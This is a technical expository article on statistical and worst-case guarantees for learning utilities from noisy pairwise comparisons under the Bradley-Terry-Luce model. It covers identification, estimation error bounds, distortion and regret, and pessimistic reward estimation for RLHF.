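# Worst-case analysis of preference learning from noisy pairwise comparisons

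## What is learned from noisy comparisons, and what is the worst case taken over?

Preference learning estimates what people value from the choices they make. In its simplest form, a researcher asks a person which of two options they prefer, and repeats the question over many pairs and usually many people. The options may be coffees, public policies, or two answers that a chatbot gave to the same question. Comparisons are easier to give than numerical ratings, but they are noisy because people hesitate, misread, change their minds, and disagree with one another. A statistical model turns the comparisons into scores, and a system then picks the highest-scoring option or trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well.

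Worst-case analysis measures how much welfare such a system can lose because it has only comparisons to learn from. The analyst averages over the noise in the answers and over who happens to give them, but assumes the least favourable underlying values that fit the answers.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Give each person a utility u(x) for each option x, a number between 0 and 1 for how good x is for that person. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the person picks x over y with probability

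σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0, so someone who values both options equally picks each with probability 1/2. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably answers follow utilities. The table gives the probability that a person picks the option they value more.

| Utility gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
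| 0.5 | 62.2% | 92.4% | above 99.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | above 99.9% |

At β = 1, more than a quarter of answers favor the option the person values less, even when the gap in value is as large as possible. The simulations in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) use β of 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, and the noiseless limit β = ∞, in which people always pick the option they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call β the temperature in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write it as η in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

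Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Zermelo used "playing strengths" γ, with x beating y with probability γ(x)/(γ(x) + γ(y)). Setting γ = e^(βu) gives the formula above. Luce's name comes from his choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The axiom extends the same formula to choices among more than two options. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, use a psychological interpretation in which a person perceives each utility with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution of scale 1/β, and picks whichever option looks better at that moment.

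The formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding 0.2 to all of a person's utilities changes no probability. β appears only as a multiplier of those differences, so doubling every utility and halving β also leaves every probability unchanged.

### From answers to a choice

The average utility of an option x is the population mean of u(x). The win rate of x over y is the probability that a randomly drawn person picks x over y, which is the population mean of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A policy is a probability distribution over options, and its average utility is the mean of the options' average utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

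The usual way to turn answers into scores is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. With two options and one shared set of utilities, if A wins k of n comparisons, the likelihood peaks where σ(βd) = k/n, so the estimated gap is d = ln(k/(n − k))/β. With more options, the MLE minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−β(u(winner) − u(loser)))) over all comparisons, with a convention such as "the scores sum to zero" to fix the free constant.

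Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this estimate to language models. Developers start with a reference policy, which is the model before preference training. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a single BTL model to all the comparisons, which gives each answer a score, or reward. Training then moves the policy towards high-reward answers, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference policy (the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's probability). The scores are the same for every user, and Gölz and colleagues describe them as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains the comparisons of many real ones.

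### One win rate, two populations

Suppose β = 5 and A beats B in about 60% of a very large number of comparisons. If everyone shares the same utilities, then σ(5d) = 0.6, so d = ln(1.5)/5, or about 0.08, and A is the better option.

Now suppose instead that 70% of people prefer A by 0.35 and 30% prefer B by 1. The majority picks A in 85.2% of comparisons and the minority in 0.7%, so the win rate is 0.7 × 0.852 + 0.3 × 0.007, or 59.8%. The average advantage of A is 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.055. B has the higher average utility, although A wins as often as before. (Raising 0.35 to 0.354 makes the win rate exactly 60% and leaves B ahead by 0.052.)

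This happens because σ flattens at its ends, so once a preference is strong enough to nearly settle the answer, strengthening it further barely changes the win rate. Had the minority preferred B by only 0.5, half as much, its members would have picked A in 7.6% of comparisons. The overall win rate would have moved by two percentage points and the average utility gap by 0.15. If σ were a straight line, the average of the probabilities would equal the probability at the average gap, and win rates would determine average utility differences exactly. Halpern and colleagues note that for any other shape, one can build two populations with equal win rates and different welfare.

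Questioning one person repeatedly would solve the problem, since many answers would determine that person's utilities up to the free constant. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is not possible when the comparisons are not labelled by person and each person may give only one answer.

### Too few answers, or the wrong kind

Several sets of hidden values can fit the same answers because the sample is finite or because information is missing. Econometricians separate these two reasons, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the distinction to Koopmans. In 1949, Koopmans proposed imagining that the probability distribution of the observations is fully known and asking what would still be undetermined. Any uncertainty that would disappear comes from the finite sample. A confidence set expresses this uncertainty by giving the parameter values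 that remain plausible after the sample, using a method that captures the true value with a stated probability. Any uncertainty that would remain comes from missing information. It is expressed by the identified set, which contains every parameter value, or every population, that would fit an unlimited sample.

In the 60% example, the identified set for A's average advantage runs from −0.052 to 0.372 across all populations with utilities between 0 and 1, β = 5 and a win rate of exactly 60%. At the low end, about 70% prefer A by 0.352 and the rest prefer B by 1. The minority's preference is as strong as the scale permits because strengthening an already strong preference for B barely lowers A's win rate. The 70/30 population is therefore very nearly the worst one for someone who picks A. At the high end, about 54% prefer A by 1 and 46% prefer B by 0.352.

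The next table adds sampling error, using ordinary 95% intervals around an observed win rate of 60%.

| Range for the average advantage of A | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares utilities | 0.003 to 0.166 | 0.073 to 0.089 | 0.081 |
| People may differ | −0.21 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.37 |

With more data, the interval in the first row shrinks to a point. The interval in the second row does almost all of its shrinking by 10,000 comparisons, and what remains causes a welfare loss that no aggregation rule can avoid. The finite-sample entries in that row combine both kinds of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (Chen, 2016) gives general procedures for such cases, where it is often hard to tell in advance whether the data determine the parameters.

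### Averages first, then the worst case

The order of operations comes from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which evaluates a rule for turning data into decisions before any data arrive. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) breaks it into three nested steps. The first step averages a rule's result over all the samples that might occur, with the hidden parameters held fixed. The second finds the parameters under which this average is worst. The third chooses the rule whose worst average is best.

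With shared utilities and β = 5, the rule "pick whichever option won more of 100 comparisons" errs about 2% of the time when the true utility gap is 0.08, for an average loss of roughly 0.002. It practically never errs when the gap is 0.5. When the gap is 0.001, it errs almost half the time, but each error loses only 0.001. The average loss is largest at a gap near 0.03, where the rule errs about 23% of the time and loses about 0.007 on average. The rule therefore guarantees an average loss of at most about 0.007 for a gap of any size.

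The analysis depends on the order of the first two steps. Alipour and Goyal describe this order as a game in which an adversary picks everyone's utilities and nature then adds the noise. Under the BTL model, every string of answers has some probability, including one in which the worse option wins all 100 comparisons at a gap of 1. If the adversary could also choose the noise, it could always produce that string, and no amount of data would guarantee anything. When people differ, the adversary picks the whole population, and the inner average also runs over the random draw of people.

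Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that when a procedure is judged by averaging over samples before taking the worst case, the guarantee describes what an average sample would yield and gives no assurance about the recommendation from the one sample actually drawn. Some methods therefore take the worst case after the data are in. Pessimism, for example, picks the policy with the highest value under the least favourable parameter in the confidence set. Halpern and colleagues likewise take the worst case only over populations that match the observed win rates.

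### Regret and distortion

Regret is the best achievable value minus the value obtained. In the 60% example where people differ, the worst-case regret is 0.052 for always picking A and 0.372 for always picking B. A policy that picks B 12% of the time has a slightly lower worst-case regret than always picking A, at 0.046, because it hedges between the two mistakes. Manski derives the same kind of split for a planner who can divide a population between two treatments.

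A more cautious criterion, maximin, ranks options only by the lowest welfare each might bring. According to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), Leonard Savage proposed regret in 1951 because he found Wald's version of that criterion unduly conservative. In an example from Manski (2024), *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, people vote without noise between a status quo of known value and a new policy. If the status quo gives everyone 0.3 and 40% vote for the change, the average utility of the new policy must lie between 0.12 and 0.58. Maximin keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Minimising the worst regret favours the new policy, even though it lost the vote, because the largest possible regret is 0.28 from keeping the status quo and only 0.18 from changing.

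Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility obtained, in the worst case over all populations the model allows. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 for elections with noiseless rankings. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give an example in which half the voters slightly prefer A but value both options at about 1/2, while the other half give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0. The vote is a tie, but B's average utility is about three times A's. Noise helps here because, under the BTL model with β = 5, the nearly indifferent half would answer almost at random, and A's win rate would drop from 50% to about 25%.

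Distortion doesn't show the size of a loss. A distortion of 2 may mean a welfare of 0.01 where 0.02 was possible, or 0.5 where 1 was possible. Regret distinguishes these cases, but it counts a loss of 0.01 as small even when that is half of the achievable welfare. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons don't determine. If the 70% majority in the earlier example values A at 0.35 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, then picking A yields 0.245 where 0.30 was possible, a ratio of 1.22. Raising the majority's utilities to 1 for A and 0.65 for B leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The regret is still 0.055, but the ratio falls to 1.08.

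Whether regret or distortion works better in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017) compared voting rules on synthetic and real rankings and found that the rule designed to minimise worst-case regret did best on average, even when they scored the rules by distortion. Kahng and Kehne, in *Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High*, also favour the difference (regret) over the ratio (distortion) when one option might bring very large benefits. Studies of people with differing utilities have nonetheless mostly reported distortion, while studies of shared utilities have mostly reported regret.

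### The common scale

Results about average utility require utilities to be comparable between people and on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that with noiseless rankings and no limit on how much more one voter may care than another, picking uniformly at random among m options has distortion of order m, and no rule can improve on that order. The 0-to-1 range is a mild restriction. Much of the earlier work also required each person's utilities to sum to 1, and Alipour and Goyal observe that upper bounds proved without this requirement still hold when it is added.

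The stronger assumption is that everyone has the same β. Answers depend only on β times the utility gap, so a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can give identical answers. Under a shared β, the analysis assigns both people the same utility gap, and it interprets more consistent answers as evidence of a stronger preference.

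## How accurately can shared utilities be estimated?

When everyone shares the same utilities, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how many comparisons people made, and also heavily on which pairs they compared.

Scores, s(x) = βu(x), are easier to work with than utilities because the probability that x beats y is σ(s(x) − s(y)), with no β in the formula. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the scores span a range of at most β. Dividing an error in the scores by β gives the error in utility.

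### When the maximum likelihood estimate exists

Number the options from 1 to n. Let m_ij be the number of comparisons between options i and j, and w_ij the number that i won. The log-likelihood of the scores is the sum, over all pairs, of

w_ij (s_i − s_j) − m_ij log(1 + e^(s_i − s_j)).

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so the scores again need a convention such as summing to zero. The comparisons must also link all the options. If nobody compared a coffee with a tea, raising every tea's score by 3 would leave the likelihood unchanged.

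Setting the likelihood's derivative with respect to each s_i to zero shows that the MLE is the set of scores at which each option's expected number of wins, the sum over j of m_ij σ(s_i − s_j), equals its actual number of wins. An undefeated option can't satisfy this equation because σ is always below 1, so its expected wins are always fewer than its actual wins. As Fang and colleagues explain, the likelihood keeps rising as that option's score goes to infinity.

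The comparisons form a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Lester Ford found in 1957 that a unique finite MLE exists if and only if one can follow arrows from every option to every other (the graph is "strongly connected"). Equivalently, however one splits the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

The condition can fail even with plenty of data. At β = 5, an option with utility 1 beats an option with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, so it has about a 51% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row. If those 100 comparisons are the only link between two parts of the graph, about half of all samples have no finite MLE.

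Analysts often add a penalty on large scores, or a Bayesian prior, which always produces a finite answer. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that the strength of the penalty, rather than the data, then largely determines the size of the runaway score. Analysts can also cap the range of the scores at β, which follows naturally from the 0-to-1 scale but requires knowing β.

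### Comparisons as an electrical network

If a single pair is compared m times and one option wins each comparison with probability p, the estimated score gap has a variance of about 1/(m p(1 − p)), which is 4/m for evenly matched options.

Suppose nobody compared A with C, but people compared both with B. The estimated gap between A and C is the estimated gap from A to B plus the estimated gap from B to C. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. If a separate route through D also links A and C, the best estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the two routes, and their precisions (one over the variance) add.

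Electrical resistors follow the same rules, since resistances add in series and conductances (one over the resistance) add in parallel. One can therefore treat each compared pair as a wire with conductance m_ij. The effective resistance R_ij is the voltage difference that drives one unit of current from i to j through the whole network. For evenly matched options, the variance of the estimated gap between i and j is about 4R_ij. In general, each wire has conductance m_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij), where p_ij is the probability that i beats j, and the variance is the effective resistance of this reweighted network.

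The same quantities come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L. Its diagonal entries are the total number of comparisons for each option, and its off-diagonal entries are −m_ij. For any list of numbers v, vᵀLv equals the sum over pairs of m_ij (v_i − v_j)². This sum is never negative, and it is zero when all the entries of v are equal, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is zero. The second smallest is the spectral gap, λ. It is positive exactly when the comparisons connect all the options, directly or indirectly, and it is small when only a few comparisons connect two large groups. The effective resistance is R_ij = (e_i − e_j)ᵀL⁺(e_i − e_j), where L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

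The shape of the log-likelihood explains why the Laplacian appears. Near the true scores, the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic with curvature L*, the Laplacian of the reweighted network. Its gradient at the true scores has mean zero and covariance L* as well. The error of the MLE is approximately L*⁺ times that gradient, so its covariance is approximately L*⁺L*L*⁺ = L*⁺.

Consider three ways to spend 900 comparisons on 10 options with equal scores.

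| Design | Largest effective resistance | Standard error of that score gap | The same in utility at β = 5 | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: 9 neighbouring pairs, 100 each | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Star: one option against the other 9, 100 each | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 100 |
| All 45 pairs, 20 each | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 200 |

In the chain, nine wires of resistance 0.01 separate the two ends, so the effective resistance between them is 0.09. When people compare all pairs, the direct wire between two options has conductance 20, and each of the eight detours through a third option has conductance 10. The total conductance is 100, so every pair has an effective resistance of 0.01, the same as neighbours in the chain. Comparing all pairs therefore gives every pair the accuracy that the chain gives only to neighbours, with the same number of comparisons.

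In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) found the same effect in votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They resampled the votes on 30 models in two ways, each with 1,650 comparisons and 110 per model. One design repeated comparisons within groups of three models, and the other paired models at random. The second design had a larger median spectral gap (95.0 versus 8.0) and gave scores closer to those fitted on held-out votes.

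### A bound for every pair at once

The resistance gives an approximate variance for one pair. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove a guarantee for all pairs simultaneously. The error in the estimated gap between i and j is at most of order

√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ.

The theorem assumes that the design is fixed, the answers are independent, the range of the scores stays bounded as n grows, and λ grows faster than (log n)². For large n, the MLE then exists and satisfies the bound with probability at least 1 − 1/n². The theorem gives the bound only up to an unspecified constant, so the formula describes how errors scale but can't serve as an error bar for a particular data set.

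The first term contains the factor log n because the bound must hold for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs at once. The second term arises because the log-likelihood is not exactly quadratic. Earlier proofs followed an optimisation algorithm from the true scores to the MLE, and needed extra conditions on the graph to bound the accumulated error. Han and colleagues take a single step from the true scores and bound the remainder, which is quadratic in the error of that step.

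The second term is sometimes larger. In one of their examples, people compare each of two options L times with every one of the n − 2 others, but never compare the two with each other. The two options have scores of log 2 and −log 2, and the others have a score of 0. The estimated gap between the two scores has a random error with standard deviation 3/√((n − 2)L) and a bias of 3/(4L). With 2,048 options and L = 20, each of the two takes part in 40,920 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 0.015, and the bias is about 0.038. Adding more options reduces the random error but doesn't change the bias.

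In a random design with n options, suppose each pair enters the data independently with probability at least p, where the probabilities may vary widely between pairs. If np grows faster than (log n)², the largest error over all pairs is at most of order √(log n/(np)) + (log n)²/(np), which tends to zero. A random graph is connected only if np is at least about log n, so this condition is only a logarithmic factor above the minimum. With 10,000 options, (log n)² is about 85, so each option must be compared with on the order of 85 others rather than all 9,999.

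The convergence is slow, however. In simulations with true scores spread over a range of 3, Han and colleagues increased n from 2,048 to 16,384 and the average number of opponents from about 34 to 96. The largest error over all pairs fell from 4.08 to 2.31, which is still most of the range. There are more than 100 million pairs when n is 16,384, and the error for a typical pair is far smaller than the largest.

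An ordinary confidence interval can also be computed for the gap between a single pair when λ²R_ij grows faster than (log n)⁴, because the error is then approximately normal, with variance given by the reweighted network. Han and colleagues tested this on the professional men's tennis circuit from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. They fitted scores to the real results, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated new results for the same matches. For nine selected pairs of players, four of which never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. The part of the error that the quadratic approximation misses was at most about a tenth of the standard error, although the second term of the bound allows it to be as large as the standard error.

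### Near-certain answers carry little information

A comparison between options with score gap g contributes p(1 − p) to the precision, where p = σ(g). For large gaps, where σ is nearly flat, the contribution is close to e^(−g).

| Score gap | Win probability of the better option | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 127 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,760 |
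| 10 | above 99.99% | about 551,000 |

This is why the general bounds contain factors exponential in κ, the range of the scores. Computing R_ij and λ from the plain comparison counts multiplies the first term of the bound by Han and colleagues by e^κ and the second by e^(2κ). At κ = 5, these factors are about 148 and 22,000.

Such factors apply when the important comparisons are lopsided, and a good design can avoid relying on those. Suppose two options differ by 10 in score. In 1,000 direct comparisons, the better option wins every time in about 96% of samples, which leaves no finite estimate of the difference. If nine other options lie evenly spaced between the two, comparing each of the ten neighboring pairs 100 times estimates the same difference with a standard error of about 0.7.

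As β rises, a utility gap becomes easier to estimate, then harder. With a gap of 0.5 and 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is 0.21 at β = 1, where the answers are nearly random, and 0.08 at β = 5. At β = 20, the better option wins all 100 comparisons in more than 99% of samples, and the data then show only that the gap is not small. For a given utility gap, the answers are most informative when the better option wins about 92% of the time.

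### What no method can beat

A minimax lower bound is a level of error that every estimator must reach for at least one set of true scores. To prove one, an analyst constructs sets of scores that differ noticeably but produce nearly the same answers.

Le Cam's method uses two hypotheses. In the chain of 10 options, let the scores rise by 1/30 at each step under the first hypothesis, so that the last option leads the first by 0.3, and fall by the same amount under the second. The later of two neighbours then wins 50.8% of comparisons under the first hypothesis and 49.2% under the second. The best test counts how often the later option won among all 900 comparisons. The expected count is 457.5 under the first hypothesis and 442.5 under the second, with a standard deviation of 15, so the test picks the wrong hypothesis about 31% of the time. An estimate of the end-to-end gap with an error below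 0.3 would reveal which hypothesis was true, so every estimator must err by at least 0.3 in about 31% of samples under one of the two hypotheses. The standard error of the MLE was 0.6, so no method could improve on it by a large factor.

The same construction works for any pair in any graph. If Δ is the difference between the two sets of scores, the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers is at most one eighth of the sum of m_ij (Δ_i − Δ_j)². For a fixed difference t between options i and j, this sum is smallest when Δ matches the voltages in the electrical network, and it then equals t²/R_ij. Choosing t = 2√R_ij keeps the divergence at or below 1/2. Pinsker's inequality then implies that even the best test for telling the two distributions apart errs at least a quarter of the time. In the worst case, every estimator therefore has an error of at least √R_ij with probability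 at least 1/4. The first term of the upper bound is larger than this by only a constant factor times √(log n).

Fano's inequality shows that this last factor is unavoidable for the largest error. By this inequality, any method of guessing which of M hypotheses is true fails with probability at least 1 − (D + log 2)/log M, where D is the largest KL divergence between any two of them. Suppose there are n hypotheses, each with a different option's score raised by a. If each option is in d comparisons, spread over many opponents, D is at most about a²d/4. With a = √(2 log n/d), this bound is half of log n, so for large n any method fails about half the time or more. The largest error is therefore at least of order √(log n/d). In a random design where every pair is compared with the same probability p, d is about np, and this lower bound matches the first term of the upper bound.

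Both arguments need only small differences between scores. Li and Xu prove that, for any fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case expected squared error of every estimator grows without limit as the permitted range of scores grows, because no feasible sample can distinguish a score gap of 50 from one of 100. Restricting utilities to a 0-to-1 scale, with a known β, rules this out. For moderate ranges, the upper and lower bounds still differ by factors exponential in κ, so they agree closely only when the range is small.

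### Rank Centrality and errors in single scores

Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah described in 2017, estimates scores from a random walk between options instead of maximising a likelihood. From option i, the walker moves to option j with probability equal to the number of times j beat i, divided by a constant large enough that the probabilities never sum to more than 1, and otherwise stays at i. The walker tends to move towards winners, and an option's estimated score is the logarithm of the share of time the walker spends there, up to an additive constant.

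The method works because, at the true win probabilities, the walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i when its time at each option is proportional to e^s. If there are only two options and A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the walker spends 60% of its time at A, and the estimated gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as the MLE gives. With more options, the two estimates generally differ.

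Yang and Ma prove the same bound for both methods. With high probability, the error in every score is at most of order e^κ (log n)^1.5/√λ, if λ is at least of order e^(2κ) log n. For the MLE, they consider the options whose error exceeds the median error by more than some threshold. Raising the threshold by a step of order e^κ √(log n/λ) removes at least three quarters of these options. After about log n steps none are left, so no error exceeds the median by more than that many steps. The same argument applies to errors below the median.

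Where both theorems apply, Han and colleagues' bound is at least as sharp as Yang and Ma's, apart from constants and range factors, and it distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones. Yang and Ma's bound covers sparser data and improves on earlier results for uneven designs. Several of those results weakened or stopped applying when some pairs were much more likely to be compared than others, so extra comparisons could worsen the guarantee. Adding comparisons never lowers λ, so it never worsens Yang and Ma's bound.

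Most of this theory assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. Yang and Ma relax this assumption by letting an adversary see an initial set of answers, and even the true scores, before choosing more pairs for people to compare. If the initial design is well connected and the new answers still follow the BTL model, the same bound holds, with the spectral gap computed from the combined data.

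Estimating individual scores accurately requires less data than estimating the whole list accurately. In *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference*, Spokoiny (2025) measures the effective sample size by the smallest curvature of the expected log-likelihood. Controlling the largest error in any score takes an effective sample size of order log n, while general theory for the whole list requires more than order n. Controlling the largest error is useful for selection because if the best option leads every other by more than twice that error, it also has the highest estimated score.

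### Utilities that depend on features

So far each option has had its own free score, which means we start with no information about a new option. Li and Xu study utilities of the form u(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of d known features and w is the list of weights to estimate from the comparisons. Comparing x with y provides information about w in the direction φ(x) − φ(y).

The comparisons no longer need to link all the options. Suppose there are four options with two features each, (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0), and people compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The first pair determines w₁ + w₂ and the second determines w₁ − w₂. Together they give both weights, and therefore the utility gap between any two of the options, even if no comparisons link them. A connected graph can still leave a weight undetermined if that feature never differs within a compared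 pair.

The matrix W, the average of (φ(x) − φ(y))(φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ over all N comparisons, takes the place of the Laplacian. Once N is large enough, every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error in the weights of at least order tr(W⁻¹)/(β²N), where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. The corresponding lower bound for the largest squared error in a utility gap among the compared pairs is μd/(β²N). The coherence μ measures how unevenly the comparisons cover the possible directions, and equals 1 when they cover them perfectly evenly. If people answer one of the two questions in the example only once and the other N − 1 times, μ is N/2 and the lower bound stays at order 1/β² however large N is. When every option has its own free score, μ reduces to the largest effective resistance among compared pairs, up to a scaling factor.

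Li and Xu also show that the MLE can exist with fewer comparisons than it needs to be accurate. Ignoring logarithms and range factors, a finite and unique MLE exists with high probability once N exceeds order μd^1.5. At that point, a bias like the one in the example with 2,048 options can still exceed the random error. Their guarantee that the largest error matches the lower bound, up to the same factors, needs N of order μd². With 100 features and an even design, the two thresholds scale as 1,000 and 10,000.

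Reward models in RLHF extend the idea by using a neural network to score an answer from its text and the prompt, so they can score answers that nobody has compared. Li and Xu's theorems apply to such a model only if the network's features stay fixed and only a final linear layer is fitted to the comparisons.

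## How should a system choose when the fixed data leave scores uncertain?

When a system can't collect more comparisons, the greedy policy of picking the option with the highest estimated score can do badly, even if the estimates are accurate on average. This is because the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose β = 5, option A has a utility of 0.7, and 20 alternatives each have a utility of 0.5. People compare each alternative with A five times. An alternative wins a single comparison with probability σ(−1), or 26.9%, and wins at least three of the five with probability 12.4%. There is a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 wins three or more and therefore gets a higher estimated score than A. The greedy policy then loses 0.2 in utility.

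If the system instead replaces A only with an alternative that won all five comparisons, it errs in 2.8% of samples. However, an alternative with a utility of 0.9 would win all five only 21% of the time, so the system would usually reject it. Pessimism generalises this cautious rule. The system lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest result.

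### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed pessimism for BTL comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Each prompt-answer pair x has a list φ(x) of d known features, and its score is θ·φ(x), where θ is β times the weights w from the previous section. If φ(π) is the average of φ(x) over the pairs that a policy π produces, the policy's average score is θ·φ(π).

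The method starts from the MLE, θ̂, with a cap B on the length of θ. It also uses the matrix W from the previous section, which summarises the feature differences in the N comparisons. The confidence set contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(W + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB²).

Here δ is the probability that the set does not contain the true weights, λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible, C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on the range of the scores. The set is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions that more comparisons tested.

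Next, the method values each policy under the least favourable θ in the ellipsoid. It measures features relative to a fixed reference vector v, whose purpose will become clear below. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest value of θ·(φ(π) − v) over the ellipsoid is

θ̂·(φ(π) − v) − f√((φ(π) − v)ᵀ(W + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)).

This is the estimated value minus a penalty, and the system chooses the policy with the highest result. The formula leaves out the cap on the length of θ, which can only make it more cautious.

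### The regret bound

Write V(π) for the true value of a policy, P(π) for its pessimistic value, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the chosen one. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, then P(π) is at most V(π) for every policy, and

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − P(π*) ≤ 2f√((φ(π*) − v)ᵀ(W + λI)⁻¹(φ(π*) − v)).

The first step holds because P never exceeds V, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The third holds because the true weights and the least favourable weights both lie within f of θ̂.

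The final bound depends only on the uncertainty about π*. A similar argument for the greedy policy would give a bound that also depends on the uncertainty about π̂, and the greedy policy tends to choose options with large errors. The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*, so the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well.

The bound has three main factors. The first is √(d/N), so halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The second is the square root in the last expression. It measures coverage and is small when the comparisons often tested the directions in which the best policy differs from v. If every option has its own free score and v represents one of them, this factor is √(NR), where R is the effective resistance between that option and the best one.

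The third factor is 1/γ. The number γ is the smallest slope of σ at any score gap the model allows. If the largest gap is κ, then γ = 1/(2 + e^κ + e^(−κ)). It enters through the proof that the ellipsoid contains the true weights. The log-likelihood curves at least in proportion to γW, while the random part of its slope at the true weights has a size of about √((d + log(1/δ))/N). The error of the MLE is at most about the second divided by γ. (With features of length up to L, κ is 2LB. Zhu and colleagues' lemma has LB in its place, but their proof gives 2LB.)

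When utilities lie between 0 and 1, κ equals β, and 1/γ is about 5 at β = 1, 150 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10. With 100 features, 100,000 comparisons and β = 5, √(d/N)/γ is 4.8, which is nearly the whole range of the scores, so a penalty of that size would overwhelm the estimates. For large samples, the quadratic approximation from the previous section replaces 1/γ with 1/√γ, which is about 12 at β = 5. Since C is also unspecified, users of the method must set the size of the penalty by other means.

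### The reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain the role of v with two answers to a single prompt, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so comparisons provide information only about the second weight. If v is zero, the coverage factor for the first answer is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A larger λ doesn't help, because the term λB² in f then keeps the bound above a fixed level however many comparisons people make.

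But the unknown first weight adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice. Setting v = (1, 0) removes its effect. The first answer's features relative to v are (0, 1), and its coverage factor is at most 1.

Subtracting v doesn't change which policy is truly best, but it changes the penalties and so can change the pessimistic choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Another option is the average feature vector of a baseline policy, such as the model before preference training. The baseline's pessimistic value is then zero, so the chosen policy's is at least zero. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

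### A case where more data never helps the greedy policy

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem in which the greedy policy fails at every sample size. It has four options and three features, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). All but one of the N comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C.

More comparisons of A with B make the estimate of the second weight more precise, but the estimate of the first weight depends on a single answer. B's score is 1 below C's, so B wins that comparison with probability 26.9%. If B wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, and the estimate stops at about 1.36 only because the length of θ may not exceed 2. The table shows the result for N = 10,000. The penalty uses v = 0 and f = 5/√N, for which the ellipsoid contains the true weights in about 98% of samples.

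| Option | Features | True score | Typical estimate if B beats C | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

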